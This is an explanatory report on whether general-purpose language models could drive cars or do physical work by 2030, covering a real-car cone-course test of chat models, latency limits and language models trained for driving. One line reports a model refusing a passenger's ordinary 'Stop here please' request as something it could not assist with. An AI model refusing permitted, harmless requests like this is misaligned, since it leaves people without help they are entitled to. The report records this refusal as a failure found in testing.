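# Could a large language model drive a car or do physical work by 2030 without other machine learning systems?

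## What the question means and what physical tasks require

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict text, then trained further to follow instructions and use tools. The leading chat models of 2026 also take images as input, which makes them vision-language models (VLMs). They can in principle interpret the view through a windscreen, and by September 2026 one of them had steered a real Toyota round a course of traffic cones in an empty car park. Robotaxis already carry passengers without a driver, but they use networks trained for driving.

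The question is whether a general-purpose model could, by 2030, drive or do physical work without separately trained systems for perception and low-level control. Perception means working out from sensor data what is where and how it is moving. Low-level control means turning an intended movement into steering, braking, joint positions or motor torques many times a second. From December 2026, "by 2030" leaves just over three years if it means by the start of that year, and just over four if it means by the end.

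### From a picture to a command

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. In Sebastian Raschka's example, a tokenizer converts the prompt "Every effort moves you" into numbers, and the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program uses the scores to choose one token, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The model generates a poem or an instruction to steer five degrees left by this same process.

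A large language model must generate tokens one at a time because each depends on all the earlier ones. Course notes from Calvin University list this among the method's limitations. A person chatting with the model hardly notices the delay, but a moving car keeps traveling during it. At 100 tokens a second, a 40-token command would take 0.4 seconds, and 500 tokens of reasoning beforehand would add another five seconds.

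A model that takes only text cannot see the road, so it needs another system to detect what is there and describe it in words. *Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving (LLM4AD)* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents such a design. One component turns the output of perception and localisation modules into sentences such as "A vehicle is located 50 meters ahead of your current position". The language model reads these sentences and writes a short program that sets, for instance, a target speed, and a control module carries it out. The model has no access to anything the description leaves out. In one set of simulator tests, Cui and colleagues generated the descriptions from the simulator's internal data to keep perception errors out of the results, so those scores measure only the model's decisions. An image could instead be given to the model as a list of numbers, but a colour image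 of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs more than three million of them, and training on text gives a model little practice at reading a street from such a list.

Vision-language models do away with the go-between. Software cuts the picture into small squares, or patches, and a part of the network known as the image encoder converts them into tokens, which join the same stream as the text, as Understanding AI's *How transformer-based networks are improving self-driving software* explains. OpenAI gives a worked example for its own models: an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which the company bills as 1,229 tokens. Anthropic uses patches 28 pixels wide, with the formula

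tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The same picture comes to 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. Anthropic shrinks any image that would exceed 1,568 tokens, or 4,784 on its high-resolution models.

In a picture of that size, taken by a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 50 metres away is about 30 pixels tall, roughly the height of one patch. Sharper pictures help but produce more tokens. Eight cameras sending ten such frames a second would produce nearly 100,000 tokens every second. Networks built for driving face similar numbers. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual image-processing stages produce thousands of tokens per frame, and its own design compresses each camera's view into a small fixed set.

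The image encoder is also a learned network, and developers often train it separately at first. But it is part of the general-purpose model and was not made for driving. A vision-language model therefore has built-in vision, however well that vision works.

### One turn of the driving loop

The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) reduces driving to four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? A driver coming up behind a cyclist, with a parked van a little further on, has to answer all four.

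A self-driving car's cameras record the street, its lidar measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses, and its radar measures distance and speed, even in fog. The software then locates the car and the things around it. Waymo's software matches live sensor readings against detailed maps made beforehand, because GPS can lose its signal, while a perception system identifies objects such as a cyclist and a van. Next, the software predicts that the cyclist will probably swing out to pass the van within the next two seconds. Prediction is hard because what each road user does depends on what the others do. The software then plans a path and speed, in this case slowing down and staying behind the cyclist. Finally, a controller steers, accelerates or brakes to follow the plan, checks the result and corrects it. The software then repeats these steps because the cyclist has moved.

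In the 2010s, most developers built a separate module for each of these jobs, according to The Gradient's *Car-GPT*. The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which one trained system turns raw sensor data into driving decisions. A learned function that maps what a car or robot senses to what it does next is called a policy.

Developers can train a policy by imitation learning, in which the network copies recordings of human or expert driving. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a score, and training shifts it towards the actions that scored well. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues used reinforcement learning with no human recordings, and their policies learned by driving among one another in a simulator. Developers turn a language model into a driving model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training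 on a smaller and narrower set of data.

A policy can be small. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents one with 68 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a leading chat model has. It drives using only cameras and takes less than a day to train on a single eight-processor server. It runs in simulators and is far from ready to work as a robotaxi. Still, a separate driving network can take little computing to train, so an engineer may well add one even where a chat model could drive without it.

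Driving is a closed loop, meaning that each action changes what the system sees next, so errors can build up or be corrected. A car whose heading is off by two degrees drifts about a metre sideways over 30 metres unless the heading is corrected. Tests that ignore this can mislead. Some early ones measured how far a planned path lay from the path a human driver had taken. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) shows that, by this measure, a plan that stays in its lane but at a different speed from the human driver can score worse than one that swerves off the road.

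Latency is the time between what the system last saw and the moment its action takes effect. It includes the time to send the picture, read it, generate the tokens and move the wheels. In 2024 Cui and colleagues wrote that processing alone takes a typical language model seconds. Delays of seconds still mattered in the Toyota test two years later. The car kept following the previous command while the model worked on the next, according to *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！*, a Chinese news article by 新智元. During a two-second delay, a car travels about three metres at walking pace and about 28 metres at 50 km/h.

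Control rate is the number of times a second the system issues new commands, measured in hertz (Hz). It is separate from reaction time, so a controller can adjust the steering 50 times a second (50 Hz) while following a plan based on a picture two seconds old. Fast hand-written control smooths the ride, but it can't respond to a child who stepped into the road one second ago, because the picture was taken before that.

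### The same loop for a robot arm

An arm picking up a cup goes through the same steps. Its sensors are usually one or two cameras, plus gauges that report the angle of each joint. The software must find the cup's position relative to the gripper in three dimensions, to within about a centimetre. There is less to predict on a table where nothing else is moving, although a nudge may tip the cup over. The plan is a path that takes the gripper above the cup and down to it, where the gripper closes and then lifts. Control then converts each gripper position into joint angles, a geometry problem that hand-written software handles well, and drives the motors to those angles, often correcting them hundreds of times a second.

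Picking up a cup is hardest in the last centimetre, because the gripper hides the cup from the camera and the right strength of grip depends on forces that a picture barely shows. But a robot arm can usually stop and wait for a slow model, unlike a car in traffic or a two-legged robot in the middle of a step.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows how a language model can enter this loop directly. According to Understanding AI, the researchers took a model trained on text and images from the web and fine-tuned it on recordings of people steering a robot arm with a video game controller. Each recording paired an instruction, such as picking up a banana, with a series of movements, such as turning two joints by set amounts and then closing the gripper. The fine-tuned model's output included "action tokens" that controlled the arm's movements. A policy that takes images and an instruction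 and outputs movements is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

In one test, researchers set out some flags and told the robot to move a banana to Germany, and it put the banana on the German flag. The robot recordings probably contained no German flags. Knowledge of the flag came from the web, and the ability to move the arm to it came from the robot data. The same split is worth looking for in every later case.

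### Three arrangements

The cases fall into three arrangements, according to what surrounds the language model and what went into it.

- An unaided model is a general-purpose model with no driving or robot training and no other learned component. It acts through ordinary hand-written control software. Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, in *DrivingBench*, ran the Toyota test to see how far chat models get in roughly this way, one command at a time.
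- A model with tools is a general-purpose model that may also call, write or train other components, such as an object detector or a walking controller.
- A model trained for the task is a network that starts from a language model and that developers then train on driving or robot data. RT-2 is one.

KE:SAI's small driving network is none of these, because it is not a general-purpose model adapted for driving. It is a separate machine learning system, and the question is whether a large language model could drive without one.

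The question's boundaries are arguable in at least three places, one of which is hand-written steering control. In the Toyota test, as 钛媒体's *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026) reports, the model set a direction and a speed, and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, turned these into steering, acceleration and braking. A controller made of fixed formulas is allowed because the question rules out only other machine learning systems, though a strict reader could object that the model never operated the brakes itself. People who use power steering are still driving. The model is no longer unaided once a learned component beneath it watches the road and keeps the lane or avoids obstacles by itself, because that component is then doing part of the driving.

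Suppose instead that a chat model writes the training code for a small walking network, trains the network in a simulator and then uses it to move a robot. The robot now runs two learned systems, so this is a model with tools, and the literal answer is that the language model needed help. But no human engineer provided that help, which may matter more to someone who wants to know whether robotics specialists will still have work.

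A chat model's maker may later add robot data to its training. The model still literally works "without other machine learning systems", because one network does everything, but it no longer supports the stronger and more interesting claim that general training is enough. Driving manuals and dashcam clips from the web do not affect this distinction, since nearly every large model has probably been trained on some. The relevant data are recordings that pair what a car or robot sensed with what it did. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether a model was trained on these paired recordings, because the leading companies publish little about their training data.

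### Four levels of driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At levels 0 to 2, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a human still does part or all of the driving, including watching the road. The levels describe the role a system is designed to perform, not how well it drives, so a system that drives badly can have a high level. For the question in this report, four levels of difficulty are more useful.

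1. A closed course at walking pace. There is no traffic, the route is fixed, and a mistake flattens a cone. The Toyota test belongs here.

2. A licence test. In Britain, according to the government's guide *What happens during the test*, this means about 40 minutes in varied traffic on a route the candidate cannot look up beforehand. It includes a reversing exercise and about 20 minutes of following a sat nav or road signs. A companion page, *Driving test faults and your result*, gives the pass mark: at most 15 minor faults, and none that is serious or dangerous. For a machine this is a short examination. A system that made one serious error every ten hours, at random, would commit none in more than nine tests out of ten.

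3. Public roads with a human ready to take over. The driving is real and may go on for months, but the person catches the failures, and each such rescue is an intervention. A system can work at this level without being fit to pass a licence test, where a rescue by the examiner would end the matter. The telling number is how often the human has to step in.

4. Public roads with nobody at the wheel, at least as safely as people drive. Regulators now use a similar standard. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require performance to match or exceed that of a competent human driver. Manufacturers must support the claim with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and must go on monitoring their vehicles after release.

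Physical work has no comparable set of ranked levels. Lifting a cup from a bare table and cleaning up a stranger's kitchen are both robot tasks, but success at the first is weak evidence that a robot can do the second.

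## General-purpose chat models driving a real Toyota

In September 2026, Ramabadran and colleagues put four chat models in turn in control of a rented Toyota Corolla in an empty car park. The three researchers had met at Axiom Math, a start-up working on AI for mathematics. According to Gault (2026), in *These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla*, they got the idea after watching demonstrations of new models painting and moving objects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.6 never got halfway.

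Some Chinese news reports likened Astra's run to passing the closed-course part of China's driving test. 钛媒体 objected that nobody had applied any country's test standards.

### The car, the controls and the course

The team fitted the 2022 Corolla with a comma four, a small windscreen-mounted computer with cameras that adds driver assistance to an ordinary car. It runs openpilot and plugs into the car's internal data network, which lets it steer, accelerate and brake. Each model worked through an application on a laptop, which connected to the comma four over a phone hotspot.

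Each model had three tools, which are functions that a model calls by writing out a command in a fixed format:

- *observe* returned pictures from a narrow and a wide forward camera, along with the car's speed, its steering and the time left on the current command.
- *set_motion* took a direction, a steering percentage, a speed from 0.5 to 3.5 metres per second, a duration from 5 to 60 seconds, and a short written reason.
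- *stop_now* braked at once.

A new command replaced the old one immediately. If none arrived in time, the old command ran out and the car braked.

The researchers arrived at these tools after earlier designs failed. At first the models planned a path, as distances in metres, points in the camera picture or a chain of curves, and hand-written software followed it. The models were poor at judging distances in metres, and a path was out of date by the time it arrived. In one trial run the car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. A steering percentage worked better because *observe* reported the car's actual steering on the same scale, so a model could compare what it had asked for with what the car had done. The redesign involved no machine learning, but it probably raised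 the models' scores, because people spent several rounds finding commands that suited chat models.

The course was a corridor of small coloured cones and tall orange ones. It ran up the main aisle of the car park, across the lot and down another aisle, with one left turn, two right turns and some gentle bends. It ended in a 7-by-5-metre zone of blue cones, where the car had to park. The route measured 127 metres along its middle. Some press accounts, including *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026), give 134.7 metres, but that is the distance the car travelled on its successful run.

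A safety driver sat at the wheel with a foot over the brake. The driver had to press a button before openpilot would move the car from a standstill, but otherwise touched the controls only to brake when the car went off the course or was about to hit something. Braking ended the attempt. The software rejected any command above 3.5 metres per second (12.6 km/h) and would have shut the system down if the car had stayed above 6 metres per second. The car never reached 3 metres per second, and there were no collisions.

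Each model had up to three attempts, all in one conversation. After a failure, the researchers drove the car back to the starting line and sent a fixed message asking the model to reflect on what had gone wrong, then another telling it to begin again. The model's weights did not change between attempts, so it could improve only because the conversation still contained the earlier attempt and its own comments on it. This is known as in-context learning. Whether a model would drive at all varied with how the researchers presented the task, but every model drove in the scored attempts.

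### Were the models unaided?

Whether the models drove unaided depends partly on openpilot, which in ordinary use is a machine learning system. Its neural network reads the camera images and outputs a desired curvature, or how sharply the car's path should bend. The network lets openpilot keep a car in its lane and brake for other vehicles. Gault reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Comma in September 2026, after two crashes involving openpilot killed three people.

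Ramabadran and colleagues modified openpilot so that the chat model's command steered the Corolla instead of that network's output. Otherwise, the test would have shown little about chat models. Their controller converted the steering percentage into a steering wheel angle. Openpilot's vehicle model, a set of equations for how a car responds to its steering, converted the angle into a target curvature. A steering controller then calculated how hard the motor should turn the wheel, within fixed limits. A separate control loop held the requested speed.

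The researchers describe everything between the chat model and the car as low-level actuation. They do not report whether openpilot's driving network kept running in the background with its output unused. The car drove over lines of cones and towards kerbs, and a human had to brake in all ten failed attempts. This is only weak evidence that openpilot's network was not driving, because openpilot's usual job is to follow lanes and brake for vehicles, not to avoid cones. The path the commands took is better evidence, because the target curvature came from the chat model.

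Walford reports that openpilot's driver monitoring, a learned network that watches the person in the driver's seat for signs of distraction, kept running. This strictly violates the "no other learned component" condition, but the network did none of the driving.

The other requirement, that the models had no driving training, rests on a guess by Ramabadran, who told Gault it was "very unlikely" that the laboratories had trained for this specifically. The guess is plausible, since hardly anyone had a reason to teach a chat model to steer with percentages and durations. On balance, the four models count as unaided, and DrivingBench is the closest so far to a direct test of the question on a real car.

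### Results

| Model and application | Progress in each attempt | Median delay before a driving command | Share of time the car was moving | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49%, 100% | 4.9 s | 85%, 65% | $9.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 9%, 10%, 45% | 22.2 s | 45%, 15%, 27% | $3.95 |
| Grok 4.6 in Cursor | 8%, 11%, 10% | 12.5 s | 35%, 39%, 53% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6%, 6%, 6% | 5.4 s | 42%, 46%, 36% | $1.05 |

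Astra's successful run lasted 5 minutes and 22 seconds. The car entered the finish zone after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, and the model then called *stop_now* itself. A person would drive the course in well under a minute, and it takes 36 seconds at the test's top speed. The car averaged about 0.4 metres per second, less than a third of walking pace, and stood still for about a third of the time. It covered about 5.6 metres per command, slightly more than its own length.

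According to the project's leaderboard, that run used 6.6 million tokens and cost $7.74, or about $60 a kilometre. Most of the tokens probably come from the application resending the growing conversation to the model at every step, since the pictures alone cannot account for so many.

Progress means the furthest point along the course's centre line that the car reached while within 4 metres of that line. This tolerance is generous, and one result depends on it. In its first attempt, Astra swung up to 5.4 metres from the line before recovering, and it would have scored 17% instead of 49% with a tolerance of 3 metres. The four models rank the same at any tolerance from 4 to 6 metres.

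The delays in the table run from a model's previous tool call to its next driving command, so they mostly measure how long the model took to decide. The time between driving commands was longer because the models also made calls to look around. It was typically 10 to 12 seconds for Astra, a control rate of less than 0.1 Hz, and 19 to 61 seconds for Fable, depending on the attempt.

The car typically moved about 4 metres between the camera taking a picture and Astra's resulting command taking effect. Fable once acted on a picture that was 55 seconds old, but this did no harm because the car was nearly stationary and had moved only 2.1 metres.

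### How the attempts failed

Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, most of them because the model misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on. A diagonal line of cones marked the left edge of the first stretch, and the models repeatedly took it for the right edge or drove across it. Sol relied on the cones' colours, which had no meaning on this course. In its second attempt, its stated reason was that the car was centred between a green cone on the left and a red one on the right. It drove straight over the line towards a planted island, and the safety driver braked. The pictures Sol had received showed both lines of cones between them, so the error was in how it interpreted the pictures.

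Astra's first attempt got much further but failed because it committed to a straight path too early. After clearing the first turn and the long aisle, it judged the car to be aligned, straightened the wheel and commanded a speed of 1.5 metres per second. The corridor then bent to the right. Astra slowed and commanded full right steering, but the car had little room left and drifted over the left line of cones. A human driver who saw the bend late would correct within a second. Astra had to wait for another picture and make another decision, so the car travelled several metres before it could correct a small misjudgment.

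Letting commands expire made the next turn harder in this car, although stopping while a slow model works seems cautious. Openpilot steers only above 0.3 metres per second, and the motor cannot turn the wheel until the car is rolling. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to make 90% of a requested change when the car started from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when it was already moving. The car also set off too fast, because the control code for Toyotas kept building up acceleration while the car stood still. Requests for 0.8 to 1.5 metres per second produced speeds of 1.6 to 2.4. In the test, 26 of the 32 large steering changes came after the previous command had expired.

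On Grok's second attempt, its first command expired, and the car was already slowing with cones a few metres ahead when the model received another picture. Grok issued its last command 17 seconds after the last picture. The car rolled 7.4 metres in that time and then crossed the cones.

The fourth difficulty was the car's wide turning circle. A request for 100% steering should have turned the wheel by 180 degrees, but the motor usually reached only about 130. The effect on the car's path follows from simple geometry, if one treats the car as a bicycle:

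turning radius = wheelbase / tan(angle of the front wheels)

The researchers' measurements fit a steering ratio of 13.9 to 1, so turning the steering wheel 130 degrees turns the front wheels about 9.4 degrees. With the Corolla's 2.7-metre wheelbase, that gives a turning radius of about 16 metres, which agrees with the GPS tracks. A quarter turn takes 25 metres of road, and a driver who starts it late cannot compensate by steering harder.

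On its third attempt, Fable drove the long aisle well, then reached the right-hand bend where Astra had first failed. It commanded a 30% turn at 1.2 metres per second, 20 seconds after its last picture. The turn was far too gentle for a car with such a wide turning circle, and the safety driver braked with the car pointing at an island.

The instructions may have contributed. They gave every model a figure of about 60 seconds for a quarter turn at full steering and 1 metre per second, which the researchers had measured in a calibration run from rest. During the test, the true figure was nearer 25 seconds. In Fable's second attempt, the car turned much more sharply than the model had predicted, and the model set 30% steering as its default. It also commanded 30% at the bend where its third attempt failed. It is impossible to tell from a single run whether the earlier decision led to the later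 one, but a model given an accurate figure would have had less reason to overcorrect.

### Knowing the mistake and repeating it

The models' comments on their own failures were largely accurate. What differed was whether the next attempt looked any different.

After its first failure, Astra proposed taking shorter steps at about 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second near bends. In its second attempt, it kept every command within that speed range, after requesting up to 1.5 metres per second in the first, and looked through the cameras 33 times instead of 13. Fable improved by reading the course correctly. It began its third attempt by writing that it would keep the diagonal line on its left, then sent four commands for full left steering and got past the turn that had stopped it twice.

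Sol wrote an equally good diagnosis. It identified its reliance on cone colour as the decisive error, and it began its third attempt by stating that colours were irrelevant and that the line was the left boundary. It then sent two commands to drive straight ahead and ended at 6% for the third time. The car contributed to the failure by reaching 2.8 metres per second when Sol had commanded 1, but driving straight at the right speed would have taken it across the same cones a little later.

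After its second attempt, Grok advised itself to send each new command while several seconds remained on the old one. In the third attempt it announced short, overlapping moves, but every command again arrived after the car had stopped. The advice was sound but hard to follow, because Grok's commands typically came 18 to 29 seconds apart. To overlap at 1 metre per second, each command would have had to carry the car at least 18 metres on one steering setting, and all of Grok's attempts ended within about the first 15 metres of the course. Grok could have made short moves overlap only by deciding faster or driving at the minimum speed.

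Ramabadran and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, and point out that other researchers have found it in games and in bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds. The gap probably exists because knowing and doing draw on different abilities. A model can explain in text why a car hit a line of cones once the outcome is known, but to avoid the cones it has to judge an angle from a picture and pick a percentage before the outcome is clear. Astra's remedy was easier to carry out than Sol's because it only required typing smaller numbers. Fable succeeded with a remedy much like Sol's, so the harder kind is possible too.

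Improving over several attempts is also less useful on a road than in a car park, because a driver on an unfamiliar street gets no second attempt. By the second attempt, a model had already seen part of the course, and the researchers accept that this helped, along with any real learning about the car. The first-attempt scores were 49%, 9%, 8% and 6%.

### How much weight the result can bear

Each model had only one independent trial, because the attempts within a conversation build on each other. Astra finished once in two tries, which is compatible with almost any underlying success rate. Fable's jump from 10% to 45% may also be partly luck at a single corner.

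The test also measured each model together with the application it ran in. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor each add their own instructions and delays, so Fable's 22 seconds cannot be attributed to Fable alone. All four models ran at medium reasoning effort. A lower setting might have shortened the delays but caused more misread cones, and a higher one might have done the opposite. The researchers plan to try several settings.

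The cleanest comparison in the data is between Astra and Sol. Both are OpenAI models that ran in Codex, with similar delays of 4.9 and 5.4 seconds, but Astra finished the course while Sol never got past the first turn. Neither response speed nor the car can explain this difference. Most likely, Astra is better at working out from a picture where the lane goes, which suggests that this ability can improve a good deal between one model and another without any driving data. However, the comparison includes only five attempts in total.

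Some of the limits made the task harder than ordinary driving. The cameras could not see the ground beside or behind the car, or just in front of the bumper, and the steering motor could not make tight corrections. But the task left out most of what makes driving difficult. Nothing else in the car park was moving, so the models hardly had to answer the third of Waymo's four questions, what will happen next. A model that was unsure could also simply stop.

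The published scores date from September 2026 and cover only these four models. The researchers plan to test more models, including ones whose weights anyone can download, run several independent trials of each, and use longer, harder courses. They have released their software, the course map and a full recording of every attempt, so others with a suitable car could repeat the test.

### What earlier tests had measured

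Before DrivingBench, researchers mostly tested language models on driving by asking them questions. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025), for example, takes written questions from the driving manuals of several US states and adds pictures that test road signs and right of way. The researchers used synthetic pictures so that they could vary the viewpoint, weather, time of day and type of sign. Models frequently struggled with right of way, which depends on where several vehicles are in relation to each other and which rule then applies, whereas reading a sign means recognising one object. Most of the models had a similar problem at the first turn in the car park, where they failed to relate a line of cones to their own position.

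A good score on questions about pictures may not show that a model used the pictures. DriveBench (2025), a separate project from DrivingBench, asked 12 vision-language models questions about street scenes. The questions covered perception, prediction, planning and behaviour, such as whether another car was moving or what the driver should do next. DriveBench also tested the models on pictures degraded by fog, darkness, blur and transmission errors, and on the text alone. The models often still gave plausible answers, drawing on general knowledge or the wording of the question instead of the scene.

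Unbalanced data helped to hide this. If most cars in a set of recordings are driving straight, a model that always answers "going ahead" will score well without seeing anything. Sol's rule about green and red cones likewise sounded sensible but had little to do with the course in front of it. Such a guess may earn a mark on a question sheet, but in a closed loop it fails within 15 metres.

Earlier closed-loop tests were run in simulators. Ramabadran and colleagues list several, some with models trained for driving and others with small general-purpose models. In the tests most similar to their own, language models drove by writing code or calling functions, and one model had a memory of earlier episodes to reflect on. Robotics researchers had used vision-language models without further training to move real robots, but those robots waited for each answer. The Corolla could keep rolling while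 the model worked out its answer, and much of what went wrong in the car park happened during that time.

Earlier projects had also put language models in real cars. In some, the model passed a passenger's wishes to a conventional driving system, which did the driving. In others, developers first trained the model on driving data. One of these models, LINGO-2 from the British company Wayve, drove on public roads.

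## Language models trained to drive

In the Toyota test, GPT-6 Astra drove very slowly, partly because it took about five seconds to make each decision. To use a language model in a car that keeps up with traffic, developers have either given the model less to do or retrained it. Some use it only to interpret what a passenger wants, while a conventional system drives. Others use it to give occasional hints to a small network that steers. In most recent work, developers retrain the model on driving data until it can output a path for the car to follow.

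### Passing on a passenger's wishes

Cui and colleagues tested Talk2Drive in a real car. It lets a passenger say "I'm in a hurry" and get a faster ride. Software transcribes the words, adds information about the weather, traffic rules and road conditions, and sends everything to a language model in the cloud. As in the researchers' simulator tests, the model replies with a short program that adjusts the car's driving. The car, a Lexus with lidar, radar and several cameras, ran a complete self-driving system, according to Autoware's *Driving by Conversation*. That system did all the perception, planning and steering.

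On three test tracks, people took over from the car up to 75.9% less often than they did with a system that ignored their preferences. A conventional system was driving in both cases, so the result reflects how well the driving suited the passenger more than how well a language model drives. The cloud model took 3 to 4 seconds to respond, which is acceptable for changing driving style but too slow for an emergency stop.

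Newer models have not removed the delay. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) ran Talk2Drive's code without a car and spoke 30 commands to each of four models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that came with the code, averaged 1.8 seconds from speech to command. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.1 seconds and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasons before it answers, once took 105 seconds.

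Some failures were unrelated to speed. When told "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 replied that it could not assist with that request. In the Claude run, the speech recogniser returned nothing for a request to slow down and move to the right lane, and the system selected a lane change to the left. Thirty commands are too few to show how often such failures happen, but a safety engineer still has to plan for them.

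Talk2Drive is a model with tools, and the tools do the driving.

### Slow hints for a fast network

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing End-To-End Autonomous Driving In Real-World Environments Using Zero-Shot LLMs*, used a language model to help steer a radio-controlled car down a hallway full of obstacles. An iPhone served as the car's camera and computer. A small trained network on the phone turned each picture into steering and throttle within milliseconds. Meanwhile, a general-purpose vision-language model worked through five questions about the obstacles and the gaps between them, then answered LEFT, MIDDLE or RIGHT. Each answer took 6 to 8 seconds, and the network followed the latest one until the next arrived.

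The researchers trained the network on only 60 short drives, none with more than one cone in the way. In the test, cones and bins stood in a zigzag, so the car had to pass the first group on the right and the next on the left. The network succeeded in 40% of runs on its own and in 63 to 83% with hints, depending on which language model was used.

The network's design explains much of the gain. It computed three pairs of steering and throttle values, one for each instruction, and a probability for each instruction. Without a language model, the software picked an instruction at random according to those probabilities. Passing the cone on either side had been acceptable in training, so the probabilities did little to favor the correct side in the zigzag. The language model chose the side, and the network handled everything that had to happen quickly.

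With moving cars and pedestrians, success ranged from 33% to 100%, but with only about ten runs for each combination of obstacle and model.

Designs of this kind are still common. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls them dual systems because they pair a slow model that reasons with a fast planner that drives. The planner is often a separately trained network, as it was in the hallway. A car with such a planner depends on another machine learning system, which the language model would have to do without.

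### Retraining the language model itself

In 2023, GPT-Driver used a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT to predict a car's path from a written description of its surroundings. In Wayve's LINGO-2, released in 2024, a vision network turned camera frames into tokens, and a language model trained on driving data used them to output a path and a written commentary on the driving. Waymo's EMMA, also from 2024, started from Google's Gemini and wrote the path as a list of coordinates in ordinary text. It was a research model that could take in only a few camera frames at a time and did not use lidar. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes both GPT-Driver and EMMA as turning path prediction into a language problem.

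Language models are slow to write a path as text because each number can take several tokens. In *DriveGPT4-V2*, Xu, Bai and colleagues count five tokens for a number such as 1.538 and about 160 for their model's full output. They therefore replaced the part of the language model that chooses words with four small output networks. Each network turns the result for one token into a target speed, a steering angle, eight future positions of the car, or ten points along the route. Hand-written controllers turn the speed and angle into throttle, brake and steering. The positions and route points serve only to improve training. The model makes 8.1 decisions a second this way, compared with 1.4 when it uses a separate token for each point.

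NVIDIA's Alpamayo models still output text. *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025) explains the design in detail, from the camera input to the final path.

**Cameras.** The model divides a picture of 448 by 280 pixels into squares 28 pixels wide, which gives 160 tokens. NVIDIA's recording cars had seven cameras, so a single moment would take 1,120 tokens, and the model needs several moments to judge how things are moving. One way to reduce the number of tokens is to combine all the pictures into three flat grids at right angles to one another, which take 288 tokens regardless of the number of cameras. Another method compresses several cameras and moments together, and needs as little as a twentieth of the tokens with no loss of accuracy in the predicted path. The main tests used neither method because they needed only two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto.

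**Path.** Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. For each of the 64 steps it predicts an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which is how sharply the path bends. Fixed equations then give the car's speed *v* and heading *θ*:

v(next) = v + 0.1 a

θ(next) = θ + 0.1 κv + 0.005 κa

A car travelling at 10 metres a second on a bend with a 50-metre radius (κ = 0.02) changes heading by 0.02 radians, or about one degree, per step. The researchers had first tried predicting positions directly, but noise in the recorded positions disrupted training. The model rounds each acceleration and curvature to the nearest of a fixed set of values, each with its own special token, so that it can write a path as 128 tokens.

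**Output head.** The language model learns to produce these tokens in training, but the car does not use them. Generating them one by one would take 222 milliseconds. A second, smaller network called the action expert produces the whole path in about 9 milliseconds, using the language model's internal results for the pictures and for its written reasoning. It works by flow matching. During training, software mixes a recorded path *p* with random noise *ε*,

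p(t) = t p + (1 − t) ε

and the network learns the direction from the noise to the path, p − ε. In the car, it starts from pure noise and moves towards a path in five or ten steps. Different noise can lead to different paths, so the network can choose to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A network that predicted the average of the two would drive into it.

The action expert, the specialist network trained on driving that shapes Alpamayo's path, also drove better than the language model's usual method of generating output as tokens. In a comparison between two models of the same size with the same training data, 97% of paths had comfortable acceleration when the model used flow matching, up from 44% when it generated paths as tokens. The simulated distance between incidents that were the car's fault rose from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres.

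The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to generate about 40 tokens of reasoning. That allows roughly ten decisions a second, about fifty times as fast as Astra in the Toyota. However, NVIDIA measured this time on a workstation processor rather than a car's computer.

### Driving data and rewards

Alpamayo-R1's training and test data come from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. The data include explanations for 700,000 short clips, each linking a decision to its cause, such as stopping because of a stop sign. People checked or wrote roughly a tenth of the explanations, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. The driving model therefore gets general knowledge from these explanations as well as from the language model it started from.

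The next stage was reinforcement learning. A reasoning model graded the explanations, a set of rules checked whether the path matched the explanation, and a third score penalised collisions, jerky movement and distance from the path a human had driven. Rewarding only the quality of the explanations raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding the consistency check raised agreement to 0.85. Before this training, the model would sometimes write that the car should stop at a sign and then continue, but plan a path on which it never set off again. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap between knowing what to do and doing it in the car park. Thousands of hours of driving data evidently do not remove this gap unless the training targets it.

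DriveGPT4-V2 learned in a simulator, first by imitating a hand-written autopilot and then under the supervision of a teacher model with access to the true positions of nearby objects. When the two models disagreed by too much, the teacher took over and the software saved the moment as a new training example. This taught DriveGPT4-V2 to recover from its own mistakes, because recordings of good driving rarely include such recoveries.

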